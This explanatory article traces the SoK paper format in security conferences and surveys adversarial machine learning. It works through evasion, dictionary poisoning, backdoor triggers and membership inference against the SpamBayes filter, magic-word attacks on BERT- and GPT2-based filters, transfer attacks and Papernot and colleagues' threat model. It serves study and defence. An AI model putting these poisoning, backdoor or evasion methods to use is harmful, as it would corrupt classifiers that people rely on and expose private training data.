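# Systematization-of-knowledge papers in adversarial machine learning

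## What SoK papers are and which attacks they organise

A systematization-of-knowledge (SoK) paper is a peer-reviewed paper that a computer security conference accepts for how well it organises and tests existing work. It need not contain a new attack, defence or theorem. The format dates from 2010, when the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, often called Oakland, first published SoK papers. Some later ones cover adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against those attacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put the number of papers on this subject at more than 11,354 on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

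### How the format began

In November 2008 the US National Science Foundation and two intelligence bodies, IARPA and the NSA, brought 43 researchers to Berkeley for two days to discuss whether computer security could have a firmer scientific basis. David Evans's report of the meeting, *NSF/IARPA/NSA Workshop on the Science of Security*, distinguished three meanings of "science". The first was the search for universal laws that yield quantitative predictions, though the participants could not agree that security has any. The second was the method of hypothesis and experiment, which is difficult to apply to security because an experiment needs a stand-in for a creative adversary. The third and most modest was the systematization and generalisation of knowledge, and the participants strongly agreed that the field fell short of it. Researchers had learned a great deal about particular vulnerabilities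 and systems but had made little effort to collect that knowledge into a general framework.

Two of the report's more specific complaints apply fairly strongly to machine learning. Each experimenter invented their own attacker, so Evans suggested a canonical attacker model that many experiments could share. Hardly anyone reproduced published experiments, partly because academics gain little by doing so. Two and a half years later, Evans's talk *A Research Agenda for Scientific Foundations of Security* (2011) contrasted "ad hoc point solutions" with general understanding, and described a field that repeats its old failures on each new platform.

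The SoK track grew out of discussions in 2008, according to *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, an online index of SoK papers. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Call For Papers* for 2010 invited surveys that offer a useful perspective on a major area, papers that support or challenge a long-held belief with compelling evidence, and realistic evaluations of competing approaches to one problem. The full programme committee would review these submissions by the usual standards, except that it would judge them on their value to the community instead of their novelty.

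The organisers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy gave their reasons for inviting SoK papers in *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions*. They wrote that the community "seems to lose memory of things that have been done in the past" and produced too many incremental results that did not add up to better understanding. Some people blamed the lack of a prominent venue for synthesis, since the top conferences rewarded new contributions. These concerns came from conversations at the conference, and the organisers gave no count of forgotten or duplicated work. They expected to accept two to four SoK papers, preferred accepting none to accepting doubtful ones, and promised not to cut the number of ordinary research papers to make room. They could only hope that hiring and promotion committees would give SoK papers full credit.

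Authors submitted 30 SoK papers in the first year, 2010, out of 269 total submissions, according to the *Archive for the 'Conferences' Category* on the blog of Evans's research group. The index lists five for that year, so about one in six got in. According to the abstracts collected in *IEEE Papers*, one team paid people to solve more than 318,000 captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and another ran eight commercial vulnerability scanners against test websites. So from the start, an SoK paper could include substantial new measurements, as long as they were of something that already existed.

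SoK papers covered machine learning from the start, at first as a security tool. In their 2010 SoK paper, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few real networks used machine learning to detect intrusions despite so much academic work on it. They argued that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks machine learning does well. Attacks on learning systems themselves became prominent in 2018, when Nicolas Papernot and colleagues presented a threat model for machine learning in an SoK paper at EuroS&P, the symposium's European counterpart.

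*Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) counted 35 SoK papers published by the IEEE Symposium by August 2017. EuroS&P followed in 2017, the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium in 2019, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in 2023 and USENIX Security in 2024. Herley and van Oorschot (2017) questioned the scientific ambition behind the format in an SoK paper of their own, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. They reviewed a decade of calls to make security research more scientific and found little clarity about what "scientific" meant.

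### Four attacks on a spam filter

A spam filter is a good place to meet the attacks, and researchers did in fact attack spam filters years before they attacked image classifiers. Take SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads by the time Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how to wreck it in 2008. It learns from messages that carry a label, either spam or "ham" (legitimate mail). Each word $w$ gets a raw score

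$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ the numbers of those that contain the word. A word that occurs in 20% of spam and 5% of ham scores 0.8. The filter then combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default it calls the message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

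The oldest attack changes the message and leaves the filter alone. A spammer adds words that are common in ordinary mail, or misspells the words that mark the message as spam, until its score drops below the threshold. Researchers call this evasion. The altered message is an adversarial example, an input changed, often slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Newer filters have the same weakness. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested six neural-network filters. On mail from the Enron corpus, one filter's accuracy fell from 98.56% to 55.38% when they replaced selected words with a token outside its vocabulary. When they used synonyms instead, accuracy fell only to 96.34%, partly because many of the selected words had no synonym. The gap still matters because a spammer needs the message to make sense to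 the person who opens it.

In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the training data to make the resulting model misbehave. Suppose an office filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the word "tender" occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the ham, giving it a raw spam score of 0.09. An attacker sends 101 messages, each containing an entire English dictionary, and the filter trains on them, correctly labelled as spam. "Tender" now occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. The scores of thousands of other ordinary words rise at the same time, so legitimate mail starts to look like spam.

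Nelson and colleagues ran this dictionary attack on a training set of 10,000 messages. With 1% of the messages under the attacker's control, the filter became so bad that most users would gain nothing by keeping it on. A spammer benefits when users switch it off. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attacker added, because dictionary messages are enormous. At 2% of the messages, the version of the attack that used words from Usenet discussion groups contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set. A narrower version targeted a single email the attacker expected, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, it changed how the filter classified 60% of targets, though Nelson and colleagues tried only 20.

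A backdoor is an effect of poisoning that stays hidden until the attacker triggers it. To plant one in a spam filter, the attacker gets messages containing a few odd phrases into the training set, labelled as ham (legitimate mail). The filter still sorts other mail correctly but lets through spam that contains those phrases. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs. Nelson and colleagues limited their attacker to messages that the filter learns as spam, which rules out this backdoor, but they warned that ham-labelled messages could enable more powerful attacks.

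Membership inference leaves the filter's behaviour as it is. The attacker has a record, here somebody's email, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. SpamBayes makes it easy to see how that could leak. The filter does not use raw scores directly; it pulls the scores of rare words towards a default $x$:

$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+N(w)\,P_S(w)}{s+N(w)}$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, and $s$ sets how strongly the score is pulled toward $x$. With $x=0.5$ and $s=1$, a word that appears in no training message scores 0.5, and a word that appears in one legitimate message and no spam scores 0.25. An attacker who can read the filter's scores could therefore send it the code name of a secret merger and learn whether anybody in the office had written about it. Several rare words from the same email, all with lowered scores, would be strong evidence that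 the email was in the training data, though a single word would prove little. This attack follows from the formula, but Nelson and colleagues did not try it.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

These results mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Nelson and colleagues specify an attacker who wants either to show the victim an advertisement or to stop a legitimate message from reaching them. The attacker's knowledge ranges from the exact text of a coming email to only the language the victim writes in. The attacker can send mail that the filter will later train on, can write any body text but not any header, and cannot choose the label. Changing one of these assumptions may change the result, as the backdoor shows.

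Separate terms describe what the adversary knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary has access to the model's internals, which for SpamBayes would be the table of word scores. In a black-box attack, the adversary has no such access but may see the exact score of each test message, only the verdict, or neither. An adversary who sees neither can build an attack on another filter and hope it carries over. Tang and Li (2025) took this approach in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*. They used a simple classifier of their own to find "magic words", inserted them into spam, and found that filters built on the language models GPT2 and BERT were susceptible. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge, for instance of a model's design but not its parameters.

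An adaptive attack is one that the adversary designs with knowledge of the defence being tested. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that measures how much each incoming message would damage a spam filter and excludes the most damaging messages from training. It stopped their dictionary attack. But a spammer who knew about the defence might split the dictionary across hundreds of messages, each doing too little damage to be rejected. This would need a separate test, because the result against the original attack doesn't show whether it would work. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could adjust their messages to get past checks on size or word distribution, but chose not to pursue "this arms race".

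### Two research communities

Security researchers came to these attacks from the attacker's side. Somebody has a reason to beat the filter, and the researcher asks what that person can do and at what cost. Many machine learning researchers came from the model's side: why does a classifier that is nearly always right fail on an input that looks almost the same as one it handles correctly? The two lines met in 2013, when, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, two groups independently used gradient optimisation to construct such inputs. Battista Biggio and colleagues assumed a classifier with a malicious and a benign class, and pushed malicious samples as far as they could into benign territory. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", worked on image classifiers and looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes the model $f$ output a chosen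 wrong label $t$:

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=t$$

That formula does not include the adversary's motive or budget. Requiring a small change makes sense for a photograph, where a person is meant to see no difference. A spammer does not need the change to be small, and will paste three paragraphs of a novel under an advertisement if that gets the advertisement delivered.

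The two starting points led to different terminology, and usage also varies within a single topic. In Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), "poisoning" a spam filter covered both adding random words to spam to get it past the filter, which is now called evasion, and the damage done when the filter retrains on that spam. Tang and Li use "data poisoning" for an experiment in which they train a filter on one collection of mail and test it on another, without anyone tampering with the data. "False positive" also has conflicting definitions. Nelson and colleagues use it for legitimate mail that the filter marks as spam, while Hotoğlu and colleagues use it for spam that passes as legitimate. In Hotoğlu and colleagues' most damaging test on Enron mail, the number of false positives rose from 39 to 3,006. A reader using the older definition would think the attack had blocked thousands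 of legitimate emails.

There are two questions to ask about SoK papers: whether they gave the two communities a shared vocabulary, and whether they changed the standards researchers use to decide that an attack works or a defence holds. Those standards needed improvement. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that withstood weak attackers but failed against stronger ones, including 13 that a single team circumvented with adaptive attacks.

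Ten years before the SoK paper of 2018, Nelson and colleagues were already sorting attacks with a scheme from an earlier paper of theirs. The scheme classified attacks on a spam filter by whether the attacker influences the training data or only probes the trained filter, whether the harm is spam let in or legitimate mail kept out, and whether the target is one kind of message or mail in general.

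## How review rules separate an SoK paper from a survey

Nelson and colleagues could include a scheme for sorting attacks in their ordinary research paper because the paper also contained new attacks. A researcher who has only a scheme needs a venue that accepts organising existing work as a contribution, and reviewers who can distinguish such a paper from a long reading list. Conference organisers have written rules for this, and the IEEE Symposium's rules have become stricter since 2010.

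### Three ways to qualify

IEEE's call for the 2026 symposium lists three kinds of contribution, any one of which is enough. An SoK paper can provide an important new viewpoint on an established, major research area. It can use compelling evidence to support or challenge a long-held belief about such an area. Or it can present a convincing and comprehensive new taxonomy. IEEE's 2027 call repeats all three. Under the 2026 rules, the programme committee may reject without full review a survey that lacks such insights.

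A survey that accurately described two hundred poisoning attacks in chronological order would fail this test. It might pass if its authors showed that nearly all the attacks require a capability that real attackers rarely have, or if they sorted the attacks by what the attacker controls and found a combination that nobody had tried.

The first organisers invited a broader range of work, including useful surveys and evaluations of competing approaches, according to the wording preserved in *IEEE Papers*. The 2026 list omits both and includes the taxonomy instead. Authors who re-run ten published attacks under equal conditions can still qualify, but they must now present the work as a test of a belief, such as that the newest attack is the strongest.

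The organisers of USENIX's 2027 security symposium distinguish SoK papers from surveys differently. They say an SoK paper should examine existing approaches thoroughly, identify gaps and limitations, and offer insights or new perspectives on a major research area. A paper should do all three, whereas the IEEE Symposium lets authors choose among its criteria, and the USENIX organisers don't mention taxonomies or long-held beliefs. In their 2026 call, they said that SoK papers might include new experiments comparing earlier solutions. They removed that sentence from the 2027 call, along with a separate category for replication papers, which had invited authors to verify, refute or refine earlier results. Anyone who wants to re-run other people's attacks for USENIX Security in 2027 can therefore submit either an ordinary paper or an SoK paper with enough analysis around the experiments.

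SaTML, the IEEE conference on trustworthy machine learning, borrowed most of its wording from the IEEE Symposium. The call for the first SaTML, circulated by the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department (UW ECE, 2022), lists nearly the same kinds of paper for testing a belief or proposing a taxonomy. But instead of a new viewpoint on an established area, SaTML asked for "an integration and clarification of ideas". That is probably easier to achieve, since authors can clarify a subject without seeing it in a new way.

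Most of these calls require that the area be an established one. ARES's *SoK Papers*, the rules of a European security conference that adopted the format in 2020, limits it to areas "in which substantial work has already been done". The Journal of Systems Research's *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK) Papers* lists covering a new research area among the grounds for rejection, but not the lack of a new technique. It also tells authors to imagine giving the paper to a junior PhD student, who should learn from it where the area stands and which problems to work on. Requiring an established area is awkward for research on attacks against machine learning, where a new type of model can attract hundreds of papers before anyone has checked the first ones. An early SoK paper might prevent a lot of wasted work, but its authors would first have to persuade reviewers that there is enough knowledge to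 organise.

Page limits matter more to SoK papers than to most others because SoK papers cite so many works. For the 2026 IEEE Symposium, an ordinary paper could have 13 pages of text and five for references and appendices. References in SoK papers didn't count towards the total, so their authors could cite several hundred works without cutting any analysis. USENIX Security excludes references from the 13-page limit on the main text for all submissions, but the final version must fit into 20 pages in total. A long bibliography in the final version therefore takes space from the appendices, where SoK authors often put their coding rules and full tables.

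### Sommer and Paxson on intrusion detection

For example, Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World*, from the first SoK year, challenged the belief that a program could learn what normal network traffic looks like, flag everything else, and so catch attacks that nobody had seen before. Despite years of research on such anomaly detectors, network operators mostly kept using systems that compare traffic with descriptions of known attacks.

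To explain the gap, Sommer and Paxson looked at where machine learning had succeeded. An online shop recommends products similar to those a customer has already bought, and a spam filter has examples of both spam and legitimate mail. Both judge new items by their similarity to examples they have already processed. An anomaly detector, however, has examples only of normal traffic and must treat anything that doesn't resemble them as suspect. This is the closed-world assumption of the title, and it suits networks badly because a new application or a misconfigured printer can produce harmless traffic that is entirely new.

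Mistakes also cost more. A bad book recommendation costs the shop almost nothing, but an analyst has to investigate every false alarm. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, ten of which are attacks, and a detector catches all ten while raising a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{10}{10+0.001\times 999{,}990}\approx 0.01$$

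or about one in a hundred. The analyst reads roughly a thousand false reports a day to find ten attacks, and will probably stop reading them. Missing an attack can be worse still, since one compromised machine may give an intruder a way into the rest.

Sommer and Paxson named three further difficulties:

- An alarm tells the operator only that some traffic is unusual. Whether it is an attack depends partly on local policy: one site forbids file sharing between users and another allows it.
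- Ordinary traffic varies enormously, even over short periods, so it is hard to find a stable "normal" for a program to learn.
- Researchers had almost no good test data. Network operators rarely release recordings of traffic because they contain private information, and the standard public datasets were about ten years old and partly artificial.

Sommer and Paxson drew on a comparison between fields, a reading of the literature and their own experience with intrusion detection on working networks. They ran no experiment and did not systematically count which detectors operators had installed, so their support for the claim that operators rarely used these systems is thin, though few readers in 2010 would have disputed it. Their explanation for the rare use is much stronger, because each difficulty follows from how the detectors work and a reader can check the reasoning. They did not conclude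 that machine learning was useless for the task, but advised researchers to state a threat model, look for a narrow class of attacks, and find out why a detector works instead of reporting only its error rates.

Under the current rules, the paper would qualify as a challenge to a long-held belief, and arguably as a new viewpoint too. It is not a taxonomy or a catalogue of anomaly detectors.

One of its arguments reads oddly next to later SoK papers. Sommer and Paxson knew that attackers could disguise their traffic to fool a learned detector, and they cited earlier work on how to do it. But they thought the practical risk was small in many environments, because such an attack takes time and expertise and most attackers go after the machines that are easiest to break into, so they recommended solving the other problems first. This was a reasonable judgement for the networks they had in mind,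 but spammers were different because their business depended on getting past filters.

The question was still open 13 years later, when Giovanni Apruzzese, Pavel Laskov and Johannes Schneider published an SoK paper at EuroS&P 2023 on how to assess machine learning for network intrusion detection in practice.

### From submission to printed review

SoK papers now usually report how the literature was chosen and sorted, which Sommer and Paxson did not do formally. *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (2026) reports four stages, which it calls standard practice: defining the scope, searching for and screening papers, coding each one, and writing a synthesis from representative examples. Its authors also followed citations backwards and forwards to find work that their search terms had missed, and revised their categories as they read.

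This last habit is sensible, because nobody knows the right categories before reading the papers, but it makes the result harder to test. If authors adjust a taxonomy until it fits their collection, a good fit is no evidence that it will suit other papers. A stronger test would be to sort new papers into the finished categories, or to have a second team sort the same new papers and count the disagreements.

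Reviewers can at least inspect how the papers were sorted. USENIX Security requires every submission, including SoK papers, to include an open science appendix describing its data and code. For example, *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), on using AI to produce and share cyber threat intelligence, lists 123 papers with the stage assigned to each and the reasons for that placement. It also provides the exact search queries, the questionnaire that 18 practitioners answered, and the prompts and outputs of four experiments.

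The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy handles SoK papers much like other submissions. In 2010 the SoK deadline was six days after the deadline for research papers, and the organisers warned that they would reject without review any late research paper submitted under the SoK label. They also promised not to compare SoK papers with research papers at the committee meeting. By 2026 both kinds had the same deadlines, but the committee still judged SoK papers on their value to the community rather than on novelty.

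The 2026 process ran in two rounds. Reviewers turned some papers down early. Authors whose papers remained could answer questions and exchange anonymous messages with reviewers for about two weeks. The committee then accepted or rejected each paper as it stood, with no conditional acceptance. Authors whose paper was rejected had to wait a year from the original submission before resubmitting, even if they had rewritten it completely. A year's delay can make much of a survey out of date if its subject changes every few months.

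The symposium publishes a meta-review of fewer than 500 words with each accepted paper, in which the committee explains why it accepted the paper and lists any remaining concerns. The authors may publish a reply of the same length alongside it. They can also revise the paper within one review cycle. A shepherd, a committee member who supervises the revision, then deletes the concerns that the authors have adequately addressed. The organisers made this change for the 2024 symposium to increase transparency and limit the changes that reviewers can demand.

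Published concerns are particularly useful for an SoK paper. Readers can test a new attack by running it, but they usually turn to a taxonomy because they have not read the two hundred papers it covers, which makes it hard for them to notice what is missing. A few sentences from experts about a neglected line of work or a category that seems forced show them what to check first. The meta-review still omits concerns that the shepherd has deleted, and the committee publishes nothing about rejected papers. Outsiders therefore cannot compare accepted SoK papers with rejected surveys, which would be the most direct way to find out how reviewers distinguish them.

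### How the format spread

The online index of SoK papers gives conflicting dates for the spread of the format. One of its pages, *Other Conferences with SoK Papers*, gives 2016 for both EuroS&P, which held its first edition that year, and the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS). The main page, *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, gives 2017 for EuroS&P and 2019 for PETS. Those years match the earliest papers that the main page lists for each venue, two at EuroS&P and one at PETS, all with "SoK" in their titles. The earlier dates therefore probably mark when each venue began to accept the format, and the later ones when the first paper in the collection appeared. The later dates are safer for published papers.

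Any count of SoK papers is uncertain because some don't have "SoK" in their titles. Sommer and Paxson's title doesn't include it, and neither do the 2012 titles in the index. The prefix appears from 2013 on, and the IEEE Symposium and USENIX Security now require it. NDSS, another large security conference, began to include SoK papers in 2026 and makes the prefix optional. According to *SoK Papers in NDSS*, the index lists only the NDSS papers that use the prefix, so it may miss some.

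AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, has accepted SoK papers since 2012, six years before Papernot and colleagues published their threat model. SaTML and USENIX Security began accepting them much later. In their 2025 call, the USENIX organisers described SoK papers as "very valuable" for clarifying complex research problems and putting them in context.

More venues now accept SoK papers, but some are less open to those about attacks on machine learning. USENIX Security requires work centred on machine learning to matter to people who study the security of computer systems in general, and warns that it may desk-reject papers that don't. ASIACCS, an Asian security conference, accepts SoK papers, but its organisers discourage submissions that focus mainly on machine learning in the 2027 *Call for Papers*.

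SaTML is the natural venue for SoK papers on adversarial machine learning, yet few of its SoK papers have been about attacks on models. The index lists 11 SoK papers for the conference's first three years, 2023 to 2025. Judging by their titles, two are directly about such attacks, one on black-box attacks and one on membership inference against language models. Others deal with fairness, auditing, interpretability, or attackers' use of AI. For 2026, *SoK Papers in IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds at least one more, on backdoors in face recognition.

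### What machine learning venues offer instead

The main machine learning conferences have no SoK track. The nearest equivalent is probably at Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal that began publishing in 2022. Its reviewers ask whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. Papers do not have to be novel, so a careful survey or a re-run of old experiments can be accepted. The editors can add a survey certification to an accepted paper that is exceptionally thorough or insightful.

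TMLR and the IEEE Symposium both publish work that organises existing results. TMLR can accept a solid survey without the certification, which it reserves for the best ones. The IEEE Symposium requires insight beyond a survey and rejects accurate papers that lack it. Authors submitting to the Symposium therefore have a stronger reason to find something to argue, but they may also be tempted to present a modest rearrangement of categories as a new taxonomy.

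The other alternative is a position paper, for which ICML opened a track in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. Its authors argue for a view, often about what the field should do next, and reviewers judge the argument without having to agree with it. An SoK paper that challenges a belief may look similar, and Sommer and Paxson's could have appeared on such a track. But a position paper can rest on a few well-chosen examples, while an SoK paper has to deal with the established work in an area, including work that doesn't support its argument. SaTML accepts both, as separate categories. Its first organisers asked for position papers with "novel visions" and at least five pages, while SoK papers could have up to 12, and IEEE's call for SaTML 2025 still listed the two separately.

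### arXiv's rule on review articles

Most researchers in both communities first read new work on arXiv, a server where authors post papers before or after peer review. On October 31, 2025, arXiv's computer science section tightened its practice on review articles and position papers. According to the moderators' announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025), a journal or conference must now peer-review and accept such a paper before its authors submit it to arXiv.

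arXiv made the change because of the volume of submissions. It told 404 Media that generative AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", and that the section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. Review articles submitted without proof of peer review will probably be rejected. arXiv described this as firmer enforcement of old rules since, as The Decoder reported, review articles had never been an official content type on the server. The change doesn't affect ordinary research papers.

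Read literally, the new practice would restrict SoK papers, because their purpose is to review existing work and the conferences accept them whether or not they contain new results. The practice also conflicts with the policies of the IEEE Symposium and USENIX Security, which both allow authors to post a preprint during review.

In practice, arXiv has accepted at least some unreviewed SoK papers. *A SoK for SoCs* appeared there in September 2026. It withholds the link to its data, citing the USENIX Security policy on open science, and reserves the link for reviewers of the submitted version. The deadline for that round was August 25 and decisions were due on December 3, so the paper was almost certainly still under review. Moderators may have treated it as research because it contains four experiments and a survey of practitioners.

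That explanation works less well for the paper on robots, whose method is a structured reading of the literature. It appeared in June 2026, the same month its authors last updated their collection of papers. Reviewers can hardly have finished with that version, although a conference might have accepted an earlier one. The two preprints show that arXiv accepts some SoK papers without a completed review, but not how many others its moderators have rejected.

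## The 2018 threat model for machine learning

Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel, Arunesh Sinha and Michael Wellman posted a preprint of their SoK paper in 2016 and presented a heavily revised version, *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, at EuroS&P in 2018. The published version omits the preprint's mathematical account of attacks and its "no free lunch" theorem, and adds a discussion of which people a system has to trust.

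Researchers in machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation were all studying attacks on learning systems, but largely separately. In 2018, Papernot and colleagues wrote that these fields still had "no unified lexicon or science". To address this, they proposed a single threat model that includes where an attack enters the system.

### The data pipeline as an attack surface

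An attack surface is the set of places where someone could interfere with a system. Earlier threat models concentrated on the learning algorithm, whereas Papernot and colleagues followed the data through the whole system. In one of their examples, a car's camera photographs a traffic sign, software turns the photograph into an array of numbers, the model computes a probability for each kind of sign, and the car brakes or drives on.

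An attacker could paint the sign, tamper with the image file, corrupt the model or change its output before it reaches the brakes. Each of these requires different access. Someone who can only paint the sign has to find a change that works despite distance, lighting and the camera's processing, while a researcher who edits the pixel values directly can ignore all three. An attacker could also tamper with the training data as it is collected, especially if the system keeps learning from new data after its release, as many spam filters do.

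The trust model determines who might do these things. The 2018 paper distinguishes data owners, system providers, consumers and outsiders, and allows each to be trusted, untrusted or partly trusted. If a company buys face recognition software for its logins, the company is the data owner, the software vendor is the provider, the company's employees are the consumers, and anyone else who can stand in front of the camera is an outsider. Papernot and colleagues did not recommend a particular trust model because they thought listing good ones was probably impossible.

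### Capabilities and goals

Attackers who interfere with training fall on a ladder, from weakest to strongest:

- Reading some of the training data. This changes nothing in the system, but the attacker can use the data to train a substitute model and rehearse attacks on it.
- Injecting new records. The spammer who mails whole dictionaries to SpamBayes has this capability.
- Modifying records that are already in the training set, or their labels.
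- Corrupting the logic of the learning algorithm, which gives the attacker control of the model itself.

At inference, when the trained model is in use, the ranking depends mainly on knowledge, with white-box attackers above black-box ones.

The gap between white-box and black-box attackers is smaller than it looks. A black-box attacker can collect the model's answers to chosen inputs, train a substitute on them and build adversarial examples against the substitute, many of which will also fool the original. The SoK paper reports that earlier work by Papernot and others did this to models hosted by MetaMind and Amazon. The MetaMind model misclassified over 84% of the altered inputs, and the Amazon model misclassified 96%.

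Papernot and colleagues classify attackers' goals by the traditional security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus privacy. An attack on integrity produces an output the attacker chose, or lowers the model's confidence enough that an alarm with a fixed threshold doesn't go off. An attack on availability keeps legitimate users from getting useful output. Confidentiality and privacy both concern exposure of the model or its data, and which one applies depends on who trusts whom. A trading firm that distrusts its customers wants to keep its model's parameters confidential, while patients whose records went into a medical model want privacy from its other users.

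The categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges. An image that makes a car stop is an attack on integrity because the attacker chose the output, and an attack on availability because the owner can no longer use the car. The paper adds that availability is hard to define for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the system around it. Two readers could therefore classify the same attack differently, depending on whether they were considering the model or the car.

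### Empty cells in the table of inference attacks

Papernot and colleagues combined capabilities and goals in a table of attacks at inference, with six rows for the attacker's access and five columns for the goal. Of the 30 cells, 13 had citations in the preprint and 16 in the published paper. The simplified version below marks each cell that has citations, and "2018" means the cell was empty in the preprint.

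| Attacker's access | Any wrong output | A chosen wrong output | Membership | Training data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, edits the input directly | yes | yes | 2018 | yes | |
| White-box, only through the pipeline | yes | yes | | | |
| Black-box, sees the full output | yes | | yes | yes | yes |
| Black-box, sees less output, has training data | yes | 2018 | | | yes |
| Black-box, sees less output, no training data | yes | 2018 | | | |
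| Black-box, only through the pipeline | yes | | | | |

Some of the blanks mark attacks that would be pointless, but at least one marked an open research question. A white-box attacker has no reason to steal the model, as the paper noted, because they already have its parameters. An attacker who holds the training data can look up whether a record is in it. But an attacker who sees only the predicted label, without probabilities, and has no training data might well want to know whether a person's record was used. Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues described label-only membership inference attacks for this case in 2020.

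A blank cell may also just be a missing citation. The table covers a selection of "seminal and representative works" and does not claim to be complete. One of the three cells filled between 2016 and 2018 cites only Szegedy and colleagues' work on adversarial examples, which was several years old and already in the preprint's table under other headings. So the table is a good list of places to look for missing research, but someone still has to check whether each gap is trivial, impossible or already filled.

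### Attacks as a mismatch between distributions

The preprint also tried to explain why such different attacks work, using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard mathematical model of learning from examples. In this model, each example is an input $x$ with a label $y$, drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution $D$. The learner chooses a function $h$ from a class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers, and wants a low expected loss

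$$r(h)=E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell_h(x,y)]$$

where $\ell_h(x,y)$ measures the error of $h$ on one example. Since nobody knows $D$, the learner minimises the average loss on the training data instead and obtains some function $\hat h$. With enough data, and a good enough search for the minimum, this is nearly as good as the best function $h^*$ in the class:

$$P\big(|r(h^*)-r(\hat h)|\le\epsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

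Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerated gap and $\delta$ the chance of an unlucky training set.

An attacker can exploit two weaknesses in the guarantee. First, it holds only if the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data. Poisoning changes the training distribution and evasion changes the distribution in use, so either attack breaks this assumption. Second, the guarantee covers only the average loss. Suppose a model is wrong on every input in some odd region that accounts for 0.1% of ordinary data. Those errors lower its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which no one will notice in a test, but an attacker who sends only inputs from that region will succeed every time.

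This gives poisoning and evasion a common explanation, and it suggests defending against them by training on data that resembles what attackers will send. It does not cover the whole threat model, and the paper claims only that "most" attacks fit the pattern. In a membership inference attack, for example, the attacker can send ordinary inputs and learn from the answers, so there need not be any mismatch.

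The 2018 paper no longer includes the formal PAC account or the game-theoretic model that penalizes the attacker for every change to an input. It keeps the observation about mismatched distributions, and its abstract still calls for a theory of how sensitive learning algorithms are to their data.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

The preprint's theorem concerns attacks at inference. It depends on a strong definition of a successful attack. Let $\dot D$ be the distribution of inputs that the attacker produces. The attack is $\alpha$-effective against the class $\mathcal{H}$ and the distribution $D$ if

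$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}E_{\dot D}[\ell_h]=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}E_{D}[\ell_h]+\alpha$$

In words, even a defender who knew the attacker's distribution and chose the best function in the class for it would do worse by $\alpha$ than the best function does on ordinary data. The paper considered and rejected a weaker definition, in which the attack only has to fool the model in use, because a defender might fix that model by adding the adversarial examples to the training data.

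Now suppose that an attacker is present with probability $q$ and uses an attack with $\alpha\ge\alpha_0>0$. The theorem states that every function in the class, and every random mixture of such functions, has an expected loss of at least

$$E_{D}[\ell_{h^*}]+q\,\alpha_0$$

The proof takes a weighted average of two lower bounds on the loss. With probability $q$ the loss is at least $E_D[\ell_{h^*}]+\alpha_0$, by the definition of the attack. With probability $1-q$ it is at least $E_D[\ell_{h^*}]$, because $h^*$ is the best function on ordinary data. For example, if the best error rate on ordinary data is 4%, an attack raises the best achievable rate to 24%, and attackers send a tenth of the inputs, then no function in the class can have an overall error rate below 6%.

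So the theorem shows that a defender can't escape the loss by collecting more data or by randomising among models of the same kind. But nearly all the difficulty is in the definition of an $\alpha$-effective attack, because the paper leaves open when such attacks exist and how much effort they would take. Its argument that they are common relies on a drawing, in which the true boundary between two classes is nearly straight where data is plentiful and very crooked in a corner where data is rare. No straight line can do well in that corner, so an attacker who sends inputs from it has an effective attack against linear classifiers.

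The theorem also does not prove that accuracy and robustness conflict. The authors called that opposition "a false one", since nobody can manipulate a classifier that is right on every possible input. By contrast, their companion theorem shows that if the defender moves to a richer class of functions, whose best member has a loss lower by $\beta$ on any distribution, some function in that class has an expected loss of at most $E_D[\ell_{h^*}]+q\alpha_0-\beta$. The benefit disappears if the attacker also has an effective attack against the richer class.

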